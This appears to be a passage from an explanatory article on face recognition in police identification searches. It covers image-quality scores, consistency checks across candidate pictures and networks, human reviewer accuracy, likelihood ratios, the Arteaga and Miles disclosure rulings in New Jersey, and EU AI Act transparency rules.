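$$q = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \lVert z_k \rVert$$

where K is the set of chosen layers, |K| is how many there are, and z_k is the list of all the numbers that layer k outputs. The length of that list, ‖z_k‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two chosen layers have lengths of 60 and 40, the score is 50. The network computes these numbers anyway, so scoring a picture took 11 milliseconds, compared with 352 for FaceQAN, an older method that repeatedly alters the picture.

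To test FROQ's score, Babnik and colleagues discarded the worst-scoring pictures and measured how many same-person pairs the network still missed. With AdaFace, the miss rate fell to 79% of its original level, averaged over eight test sets and over discards of up to 20%. Discarding pictures at random would leave it at about 100%. The best competing method, which needs its own training, lowered it to 76%. When the 500 setup pictures included no degraded ones, FROQ lowered it only to 86%, so the choice of layers depends on including degraded pictures in the setup.

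### How well quality scores predict misses

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* similarly tests developers' software. It compares webcam pictures from airport arrivals with good visa-style portraits, setting the threshold of each of 15 accurate recognition algorithms so that the algorithm misses 1% of same-person pairs. It then discards the 1% of webcam pictures with the lowest quality scores. If the scores were perfect, these would be exactly the pictures that cause the misses, and the miss rate would fall to zero.

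According to NIST, the software doesn't in practice pick out exactly the pictures that cause misses. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 webcam pictures cause misses, and the software discards the 1,000 pictures with the lowest scores. If only 300 of the discarded pictures would have caused misses, the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, and 700 travellers have to pose again for no reason. The software predicts misses best for the very worst pictures. When NIST set the thresholds to miss 5% of pairs instead of 1%, discarding the lowest-scoring pictures brought a smaller relative improvement.

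Part of the shortfall comes from how NIST tests the quality software rather than from the software itself. NIST scores only the webcam picture, but a pair can also fail because the portrait is old or the person's appearance has changed.

### Naming the defect

Some programs report separate measurements, such as the angle of the head or the amount of blur, because a traveller can't tell from a low score whether to look up or take off a hat. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) tested these programs on pictures with known defects in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*. For blur and compression, they used a rank correlation, which has an absolute value of 1 if the software puts the pictures in exactly the right order.

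| Defect | Measure | Best program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the side | Average error, one of three test sets | 2.9 degrees | 16.8 degrees |
| Part of the face covered | Average error, as a share of the face | 4 points | 28 points |
| Motion blur | Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Compression | Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.18 |

The test for covered faces had only 30 pictures, and some developers may have counted beards or glasses frames as coverings. The blur and compression were artificial, added to booking photographs one at a time. These results are from April 2024, and NIST has since tested newer programs.

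Knowing which defect a picture has is most useful when someone can retake it. An investigator working from a surveillance video can't retake the picture, but can look for a frame in which the face is turned less, or decide not to search at all.

Jiang and colleagues also had people rate noise, sharpness, colour, contrast and overall quality for their surveillance collection. They point out that a picture can look bad and still be easy for a network to recognise, because networks tolerate many kinds of damage. They also note that quality scores designed for recognition rarely account for enhancement software. A face that such software has sharpened with invented detail might therefore pass a quality check.

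### Why a good picture can still give a false match

A false match can happen because two people look alike, which a quality score for a single picture doesn't measure. If the gallery contains Alice's twin but not Alice, a perfect picture of Alice will probably return the twin with a high similarity score. Better light or focus would make the resemblance clearer.

The tests also don't measure false matches. Babnik and colleagues describe a good picture as one that is unlikely to cause a false match, but in their experiments they fix the false match rate at 0.1% and count only missed matches. NIST's overall quality scores are likewise tested only against missed matches. A quality check can still prevent some false matches, such as those between two very poor pictures whose embeddings are close together. But in the experiment with damaged synthetic faces, false positives were most common when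 the picture was almost undamaged, and a quality check would let those pictures through.

### Checking the candidate's other pictures

The second kind of check looks for signs that the person sought isn't in the gallery. Police databases often hold several pictures of the same person. In a 2025 study, Bhatta and colleagues used the ranks of the other pictures of the top-ranked person to judge whether the top result was likely to be right.

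Suppose everyone in a gallery has four pictures. If Alice is enrolled, a search with a new photo of her might put her pictures at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6. If she isn't enrolled, Beth might come first because one of Beth's pictures has the same lighting and expression as the search photo. Beth's other pictures don't share these, so they might rank 85th, 410th and 2,300th. The wide spread suggests that the first picture ranked first by chance.

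Bhatta and colleagues searched for each person in a set of booking photographs twice, once with four of the person's own pictures in the gallery and once without. They then trained a small network to use the ranks of the top candidate's other three pictures to tell which kind of search had produced them. The table shows how often the network was right for Black men, the largest group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

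| Probe | Ranks from FaceNet (2015) | Ranks from AdaFace (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| Blurred | 70.0% | 97.4% |
| Simulated air turbulence | 80.1% | 97.5% |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 54.1% | 93.3% |

With FaceNet, the method became almost useless on shrunken pictures. It was right exactly 50% of the time for both Black and White women. FaceNet's embeddings of these pictures were so poor that even an enrolled person's own photographs no longer ranked near the top.

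Bhatta and colleagues attribute the improvement to the margin losses used to train newer networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because ArcFace is also trained with a margin loss, yet on a second collection the method was right for 70% to 72% of shrunken pictures with ArcFace, compared with 90% to 94% with AdaFace.

They also report that an ordinary score threshold was right only 71% of the time on undamaged pictures. This comparison makes thresholds look worse than they are, because the researchers chose a very strict one, which rejects many enrolled people. In a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, a threshold chosen to balance false matches against false rejections did far better on similar photographs.

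The rank method also can't work if the candidate has only one picture in the gallery, as in most passport databases. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of damage, but a real surveillance picture may have several kinds of damage at once.

### Letting ten networks vote

Another check is whether several networks return the same person. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) used ten copies of AdaFace with the same design and training pictures but different random starting weights. Their rule treats the person in the search photo as enrolled in the gallery only if all ten copies rank the same person first.

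In one example, the man in the probe had two pictures in the gallery. Six networks ranked one picture first and four ranked the other first, so all ten picked the same man. When the researchers removed both pictures, the networks returned four different men between them.

A made-up search with four networks shows why a vote can succeed where a threshold fails. The probe is a blurred picture of Alice.

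| Network | Top result if Alice is enrolled | Score | Top result if she isn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.41 | Beth | 0.40 |
| 2 | Alice | 0.38 | Carol | 0.39 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.40 | Beth | 0.37 |
| 4 | Alice | 0.39 | Dana | 0.41 |

A threshold of 0.5 rejects all eight results, and 0.35 accepts them all. No threshold in between separates the right results from the wrong ones, because their scores overlap. The vote is unanimous only when Alice is enrolled.

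Pangelinan and colleagues tested the rule on booking photographs of Black men, searching for 2,123 men in galleries of up to 12,926 people. They used the original probes and three damaged versions: one with a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, one shrunk to 18 by 18 pixels (about 6 pixels between the eyes), and one shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels (about 5 between the eyes).

They compared the vote with two thresholds. One was fixed at 0.495, which works well for good pictures. The other was the best possible threshold for each gallery and kind of damage, which no operator could know in advance. The table gives results for a gallery of 12,500 people with two pictures each. The first figure in each cell is the share of enrolled men that the method treated as enrolled, and the second is the share of absent men that it treated as absent.

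| Probe | Unanimous vote | Fixed threshold | Best threshold for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% / 93.9% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% |
| Blurred | 86.4% / 97.4% | 33.0% / 100% | 91.1% / 91.2% |
| 18 pixels | 84.3% / 96.5% | 33.0% / 100% | 89.5% / 89.4% |
| 14 pixels | 33.2% / 98.4% | 0.9% / 100% | 64.1% / 65.4% |

The fixed threshold failed on damaged pictures because the scores of enrolled men fell below it. The vote was about as accurate overall as the best threshold, needed no adjustment, and picked the right person more reliably. At 14 pixels, when the vote recognized an enrolled man as enrolled, it returned the right man in at least 97% of cases, compared with 66% to 84% for the best threshold. But it missed two thirds of the enrolled men at that size, so disagreement between networks is weak evidence that a person isn't in the gallery.

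### When all ten are wrong

On the original pictures, the vote did worse than a fixed threshold. In 6.1% of searches for men who weren't in the gallery, all ten networks returned the same wrong man.

How much this matters depends on how often the person sought is in the gallery. Suppose police make 1,000 searches with good pictures, and only 100 are for people in the gallery. The vote would be unanimous for all 100, but also for about 55 of the other 900, so more than a third of the unanimous results would be wrong. The fixed threshold would produce only about two wrong results. With 14-pixel pictures, the vote would be unanimous for about 33 people in the gallery and 14 who are not, so nearly a third of the unanimous results would still be wrong.

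Checking a match with ten networks gives much less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. When Pangelinan and colleagues used only two networks, both returned the same wrong man in about 35% of searches with good pictures. If each of the other nine networks independently had a 35% chance of returning the same wrong man as the first, all ten would do so in about one search in 14,000. They did so in about one in 16. The networks make similar mistakes, probably because some men look alike and because all ten networks learned from the same pictures.

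Networks with different designs and training sets might pick the same wrong person less often, but the study didn't test this. It also used artificially degraded images, only one demographic group, and a gallery hundreds of times smaller than NIST's. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that a larger gallery gives the networks more chances to pick the same look-alike.

The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows both warning signs. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), police ran two algorithms on a gallery of about 49 million pictures, and each returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired driving-licence photograph was ninth on one list, but his current one, which was also in the gallery, wasn't on it. Neither photograph was on the other list. This doesn't prove that either check would have worked, because the picture police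 searched with was poor and one algorithm dated from 2011, so a correct match might have looked just as inconsistent.

### Why a search returns look-alikes

A person usually makes the last check by comparing the probe image with the candidates. This is harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has selected the most similar faces in the gallery, and a larger gallery usually contains closer look-alikes.

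A longer list of candidates raises the risk of a false match. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one look-alike in 100, they will accept two or three from a list of 243 wrong candidates, on average.

Merino and colleagues summarise earlier tests in which accuracy depended heavily on the choice of faces. In one test, untrained people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly, but the photographs of the same person came from a single session. In two other tests, researchers used an algorithm to choose difficult pairs, and typical accuracy was between 56% and 68%. These harder tests are closer to what a reviewer of search results does.

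### Comparing small faces by eye

Merino and colleagues then measured how well people match faces when one of them is also very small. They showed 320 pairs of booking photographs to 100 untrained students and university staff. One picture in each pair was sharp, and the other had only 5 to 30 pixels between the pupils. To imitate a candidate list, the researchers used an ArcFace network to choose pairs of different people with high similarity scores and pairs of the same person with low scores.

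Participants had 15 seconds to answer "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably not" or "no". In the certainty figure, a "yes" or "no" counts as 100%, either "probably" answer as 50% and "unsure" as zero.

| Pixels between the pupils | People, correct | People, certainty | ArcFace, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
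| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

At 10 pixels, what the example surveillance camera records at 10 metres, people were right about half the time but almost as certain as at 30 pixels. They recognised 44.0% of the same-person pairs and rejected 57.4% of the different-person pairs. A reviewer this inaccurate would accept many false matches and reject many correct ones.

The researchers seem to have counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which could explain why the 35.9% at 5 pixels is lower than guessing would give. "Unsure" may be the best answer for such a picture. The certainty figure of 70.7% means that at most 29.3% of the answers were "unsure". Even if that many were, only about 51% of the other answers were right, so people who did give an answer were at best about as accurate as guessing.

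ArcFace's 26.6% is harder to interpret. ArcFace was usually wrong about both same-person and different-person pairs, and scores that fall too low would explain only the errors on same-person pairs. A possible explanation is that pictures in which the software couldn't find a face were counted as errors.

Trained examiners would probably do better than students, but not on every picture. In an earlier study that Merino and colleagues describe, forensic experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best surveillance pictures and 45% to 54% with the worst.

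### Examiners and algorithms together

In 2018, NIST and three universities published a test of 87 trained facial examiners, 13 people with exceptional natural ability to recognize faces, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. Everyone rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. The facial examiners did significantly better than the fingerprint examiners and students, and the best algorithm was about as good as a highly trained examiner. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings.

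Those algorithms date from 2015 to 2017, so the study no longer shows how people compare with current software. Its more lasting result is that a person and an algorithm can correct each other when their mistakes differ. The researchers combined people's and algorithms' ratings of the same pairs of faces, but did not test this in real casework. In a police search, the algorithm selects the face before the examiner sees it, so the examiner's opinion is not independent of the algorithm's result.

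### Does the software's suggestion sway the reviewer?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Merino and colleagues warn that it is especially dangerous in police work, but their experiment doesn't measure it, because they didn't tell participants which pairs the software had matched. The 2018 study doesn't measure it either. The line-up experiment with innocent look-alikes showed that people are drawn to a face the software has picked, but the resemblance alone could explain that.

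The Williams case is consistent with automation bias. The analyst noted that the probe image was poor, but still reported several features that matched Williams. Someone who expects a match may look harder for similarities than for differences. We can't tell from one case whether the analyst would have seen the same similarities without the candidate list.

A direct test would show reviewers the same pairs of faces labelled "match", "no match" or not at all, with some of the labels wrong. The change in their answers would measure the effect of the label separately from the difficulty of the faces.

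### What each check catches

The table compares the checks in four situations. The entries for twins and siblings are inferences from how the methods work.

| Situation | Quality score | Candidate's other pictures | Vote between networks | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small or blurred probe, person enrolled | Should flag the picture | Often still works with a recent network | Often loses the right person | Close to guessing on the smallest faces |
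| Good probe, person not enrolled | No warning | Caught nearly all in small tests | Missed about 6% in a small gallery | May accept a look-alike |
| Good probe, twin or sibling enrolled instead | No warning | Probably misses it, because all the sibling's pictures look similar | Probably misses it | Likely to accept it |
| Only one picture of each person enrolled | Works as usual | Can't run | Can run | Works as usual |

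The checks can also fail together. A close look-alike can rank first in every network's results, have several pictures near the top of the list and convince the reviewer. An operator who treats these as three independent confirmations will be too confident, because all three may come from the same resemblance.

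## Is a tested error rate enough, or does a match need an explanation?

Someone arrested after a face search could ask the police how often the software picks the wrong person when given pictures like theirs, and why it picked them. Testers can measure the error rate without understanding how the network works, but nobody can yet reliably explain why it picked a particular person. People disagree about whether the error rate is enough.

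### The case for relying on tests

Forensic science already depends on experts who can't fully explain their judgements, such as fingerprint examiners, who decide whether two prints match without a complete set of written rules. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended treating such examiners as black boxes. Researchers give many examiners samples whose origin only the researchers know, then count the wrong answers. The council argued that long experience does not make a method valid without such studies. It also wanted experts to show that the samples in the studies resembled those in the case.

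US courts have moved in the same direction. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges consider whether anyone has tested a method and what its error rate is. Under the older *Frye* test, they mainly considered whether specialists accepted it. In *State v. French G. Lee*, a man convicted of burglary challenged the fingerprint evidence before the New Jersey Supreme Court, partly because it lacked empirical testing. The prosecution pointed to nearly 100 years of acceptance. The court ordered a hearing on whether the evidence met the state's current standard but did not overturn the conviction, according to Mealey's *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court* (2026). Face recognition, which has a shorter history of use, also needs a tested error rate.

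A network is easier to test than a human examiner, because it can compare millions of pairs and being watched doesn't affect its results. Tests can also expose a fault that nobody has found by looking inside the network. The Policing Project describes a 2020 trial, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which volunteers wore face masks. Error rates for masked faces were higher on average for people with darker skin, and developers learned from this what to fix.

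If a tested error rate is enough, reasons matter only when they reduce mistakes. Suppose one system gives no reasons and names an innocent person in 1 of every 1,000 searches, while another gives convincing reasons but names an innocent person in 20 of every 1,000. An innocent person is safer with the first system.

The argument works only if somebody has measured the error rate under the conditions of the case, and almost nobody has done that for police searches with surveillance pictures. An error rate is also an average over many searches, so it can't show whether a particular search picked a look-alike.

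### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against this position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't agree with the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

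Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. It can use more than 100 pieces of information, so a typing mistake in one may change the result without anyone noticing. A few rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately, and anyone could check them. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well.

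For face recognition, the strongest version of her argument is that an average error rate can hide individual mistakes. Suppose a system names the wrong person in only one search in 1,000, but in the search under review, most of the score came from a shadow that happened to fall the same way in both pictures. A reviewer who knew only the error rate would probably accept the match, although reading the calculation would have led them to reject it.

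However, Rudin's evidence is strongest for data whose entries already mean something, such as age or number of convictions, while face recognition starts from pixels. Designs that split the score by location are about as accurate as ordinary networks on web photographs, but they wouldn't show the reviewer that a shadow was the cause. Designs that use words make many more mistakes. No fully readable system matches the accuracy of ordinary face networks, so Rudin's rule doesn't yet rule them out.

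Her argument does show that a heat map is not proof that a match is right, and supporters of testing should agree.

### How strong is the evidence from one comparison?

Forensic scientists have a way to describe the strength of a single comparison without explaining how the network made it. They calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a score occurs when two pictures show the same person with how often it occurs when they don't:

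$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{same person})}{P(s \mid \text{different people})}$$

Here s is the similarity score. The examiner estimates both probabilities from reference pairs, which are pairs of pictures of people whose identities are known. The ratio then updates the odds that the suspect is the person in the picture:

$$\text{odds after the comparison} = \text{LR} \times \text{odds before it}$$

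Suppose the man in a security video is one of 10,001 people who were in a building, and nothing yet distinguishes the suspect from the others. The odds that the suspect is the man in the video are 1 to 10,000. The software compares only the suspect's portrait with the video and gives a score of 0.50. In the reference data, 2% of same-person pairs and 0.01% of different-person pairs score about 0.50, so this score is 200 times more likely if the pictures show the same person. The odds become 200 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 50, which is a probability of about 2%.

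This is low, even though the score is 200 times likelier for the same person, because there are so many innocent people. If the software compared all 10,000 of them with the video, about one would score 0.50 by chance, and the guilty person has only a 2% chance of getting that score. An investigator who took "200 times likelier" to mean odds of 200 to 1 that the suspect is guilty would overstate the odds by a factor of 10,000.

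Other evidence can raise the odds that the suspect is the man in the video. If the phone records are 500 times more likely if he is that man than if he is not, odds of 1 to 50 become 10 to 1. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, and a match and a later line-up identification may not be.

A police search needs a different calculation, because the software has picked the suspect for his high score. The examiner must account for the other people's scores and the chance that the guilty person isn't in the gallery.

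### When the reference pictures don't fit the case

The ratio of 200 is correct only if the reference pairs resemble the pictures in the case. The next table uses made-up figures to show what the same score of 0.50 could mean with different reference pictures.

| Reference pairs | Same-person pairs scoring about 0.50 | Different-person pairs scoring about 0.50 | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the comparison |
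|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two well-lit frontal portraits | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 1 to 50 |
| A dark side view and a well-lit frontal portrait | 6% | 0.01% | 600 | About 1 to 17 |
| Two dark side views | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 1 to 500 |

Two good portraits of the same person usually score well above 0.50. If one picture is a dark side view, the score for the same person often drops to about 0.50, so that score is stronger evidence of a match than it would be between two good portraits. If both pictures are dark side views, pictures of different people also reach 0.50 more often, because the embeddings of poor pictures lie closer together. An examiner who used scores from good portraits to interpret a 0.50 between two dark side views would overstate the evidence tenfold.

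The direction of the error is hard to predict, because a turned head can raise strangers' scores too, and the ratio in the second row could then fall instead of rising. A mixed reference set can also make the match look too strong, because strangers of the suspect's own sex, age and origin tend to score higher against him.

Suitable reference pictures may also be scarce. With 1,000 different-person pairs of dark side views, the examiner would expect only two to score about 0.50, but could easily find one or five by chance. The estimated ratio would be 40 if one pair scored about 0.50 and 8 if five did.

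Testers can check whether an examiner's ratios are too high without examining the inside of the network. A ratio of 200 means that a score is 200 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. So no more than 0.5% of different-person pairs should get ratios of 200 or more, even if every same-person pair does. If 3% of them do in a new test, the method exaggerates the evidence.

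When a match is reported as a likelihood ratio, an expert for the defence can challenge the reference pictures, the choice of people or the starting odds. But the ratio doesn't show which part of the face produced the score.

### What Francisco Arteaga's lawyers asked for

The leading American dispute over access to such information began with a robbery in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), detectives sent a still from security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police. A detective there chose a still, searched with it and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him from photo line-ups.

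Arteaga said he had been with relatives in New York State that day. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), a family friend who saw him there died before he could confirm it, and a judge kept Arteaga in jail to await trial.

His lawyers asked for 13 items of information about the search. They argued that its reliability depended on the software and on the operator's choices at every step, including which candidate to send to the detectives. The prosecution supplied the top ten candidates with their scores, the images and some handwritten notes. The trial judge refused the rest because the prosecution planned to rely on the witnesses, not the software.

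The appeal court ordered the prosecution to hand over all 13 items. It reasoned that if the software had suggested the wrong man, the robber would not have been in the line-up. The software's reliability therefore affected the value of the witnesses' identifications, even if no jury ever saw the match. The court still allowed the identifications as evidence, but Arteaga could use the disclosed material to challenge them.

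### The ruling in State v. Miles

Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed that result in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had an Instagram account and an informant's nickname for a man seen nearby. A search with the account's profile photograph led them to Tybear Miles. His lawyer requested the same 13 items, and the trial judge ordered all of them.

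The prosecution had produced four pages that appeared to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one, and five pictures of him took the first five places in the other. The New Jersey State Police had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches. Although several people recognised Miles in pictures from before the shooting, no witness identified him as the gunman.

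On 24 June 2026 the court unanimously refused to require disclosure of the same 13 items in every case. It ordered the prosecution to identify the software and show how the police had used it, but reversed the earlier order to disclose the source code and other trade secrets. If the prosecution gives a good reason to keep those secret, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for them. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed statement from an expert. Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be.

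The table groups the 13 items by what they could tell the defence.

| Information requested | What the defence could learn | Result in Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Software name and version, error rates, NIST results | How often this product makes mistakes | Disclose, including public documents on error rates |
| Original search picture and edited copies | Whether the tests used similar pictures | Disclose |
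| Candidates, scores and the scale of the scores | How strong the match was, and who else resembled the picture | Disclose; the prosecution had already supplied part |
| Database, operator's report and training | Who was searched, and how the operator chose a candidate | Disclose |
| Source code | How the program works, including possible faults | Not yet; requires a particularized need |
| List of facial measurements and their weights | Why the software gave this score | Not addressed separately |

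The ruling applies only in New Jersey, and the ACLU of New Jersey calls it one of the first of its kind from a state's highest court. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) says it requires disclosure whenever prosecutors use face recognition in a criminal case. The court was more cautious, deciding on the facts of this case but adding that a defendant would need such basic information in most cases.

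### Test data and reasons are different demands

Most of the 13 items are requests for test results, settings and records, which police and developers can supply with current technology. New Jersey's Attorney General opposed giving defendants the software's "inner workings" without a strong need, but accepted that prosecutors should disclose the search image and the matches.

A product's published error rate may not apply to the search that police ran, because they may have used different settings. Michael King, a biometrics expert who advised the court in Miles, said that police often relax settings that support accuracy, for example by lowering the threshold to fill a candidate list. The defence can't judge whether a NIST result is relevant without knowing the version, threshold and picture that police used.

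The request for facial measurements is different because a modern embedding network does not produce a list of them. The appeal court in Arteaga, citing a 2013 article, described software that measures "nodal points" on the face. That description fits early systems better than networks that produce 512 unlabelled numbers. If a court ordered a developer to list the measurements behind a match, the developer could supply only an after-the-fact account that might be wrong.

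Source code wouldn't explain a match either. It contains the instructions for running the network, while the millions of weights learned in training are usually stored in a separate file. Experts can still find faults in the code, such as an error in how the program aligns faces. In an earlier New Jersey case, *State v. Pickett*, the defence won access to the source code of DNA software under a protective order, which lets experts examine trade secrets without making them public.

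A working copy of the software would often be more useful to a defendant than the code. The robber in the Arteaga case wore a hat, as robbers often do. If a defendant suspects that a hat influenced a match, an expert could search again with other stills and with the hat covered, and compare pictures of different people wearing similar hats. The expert might find that the score is weak evidence without learning exactly how the network calculated it.

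This weakens the claim that a fair challenge always requires an explanation from the network, but even a low published error rate from laboratory tests isn't enough. An accused person needs evidence of how accurate the network is on pictures like the one in the case, and records of what the police did with that picture.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act combines both demands. It treats remote biometric identification, such as searching for a stranger from a street camera, as high-risk. It doesn't put ordinary verification, such as unlocking a phone, in that category. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including these:

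| Article | What it requires | Start date for biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Developers must tell operators how accurate the system is and what may reduce its accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to monitor and override the system, and two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86, right to explanation | Operators must explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading, but unclear in practice |

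Article 13 mainly requires test data, along with information that helps operators interpret the output. It doesn't require the network's inner workings to be understandable.

The two-person check in Article 14 has a large exception. According to Holistic AI's *Article 14*, the check doesn't apply to police, migration or border systems where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The introduction to the Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, also allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. If both compare the same two similar faces, they may make the same mistake.

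The start date for Article 86 is uncertain because the amendment didn't specifically postpone it. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to biometric identification until December 2027. Police systems already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act's high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly first.

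Eurasia Review notes that when police use live face recognition in public places, the Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This rule is already in force, and it requires other evidence even when the system's error rate has been tested and the match can be explained.

The AI Act's right to explanation may not oblige anyone to say why two faces matched. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A police force could probably comply by saying that the software ranked the suspect first, two officers agreed, and a witness placed him at the scene. AlgoSoc argues that the right is narrower than this, because it applies only where EU data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't already provide an explanation. The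 GDPR doesn't cover police investigations, so this limit matters more for private operators such as shops. Article 86 also allows exceptions in national law, so what a suspect can learn may depend on the country.
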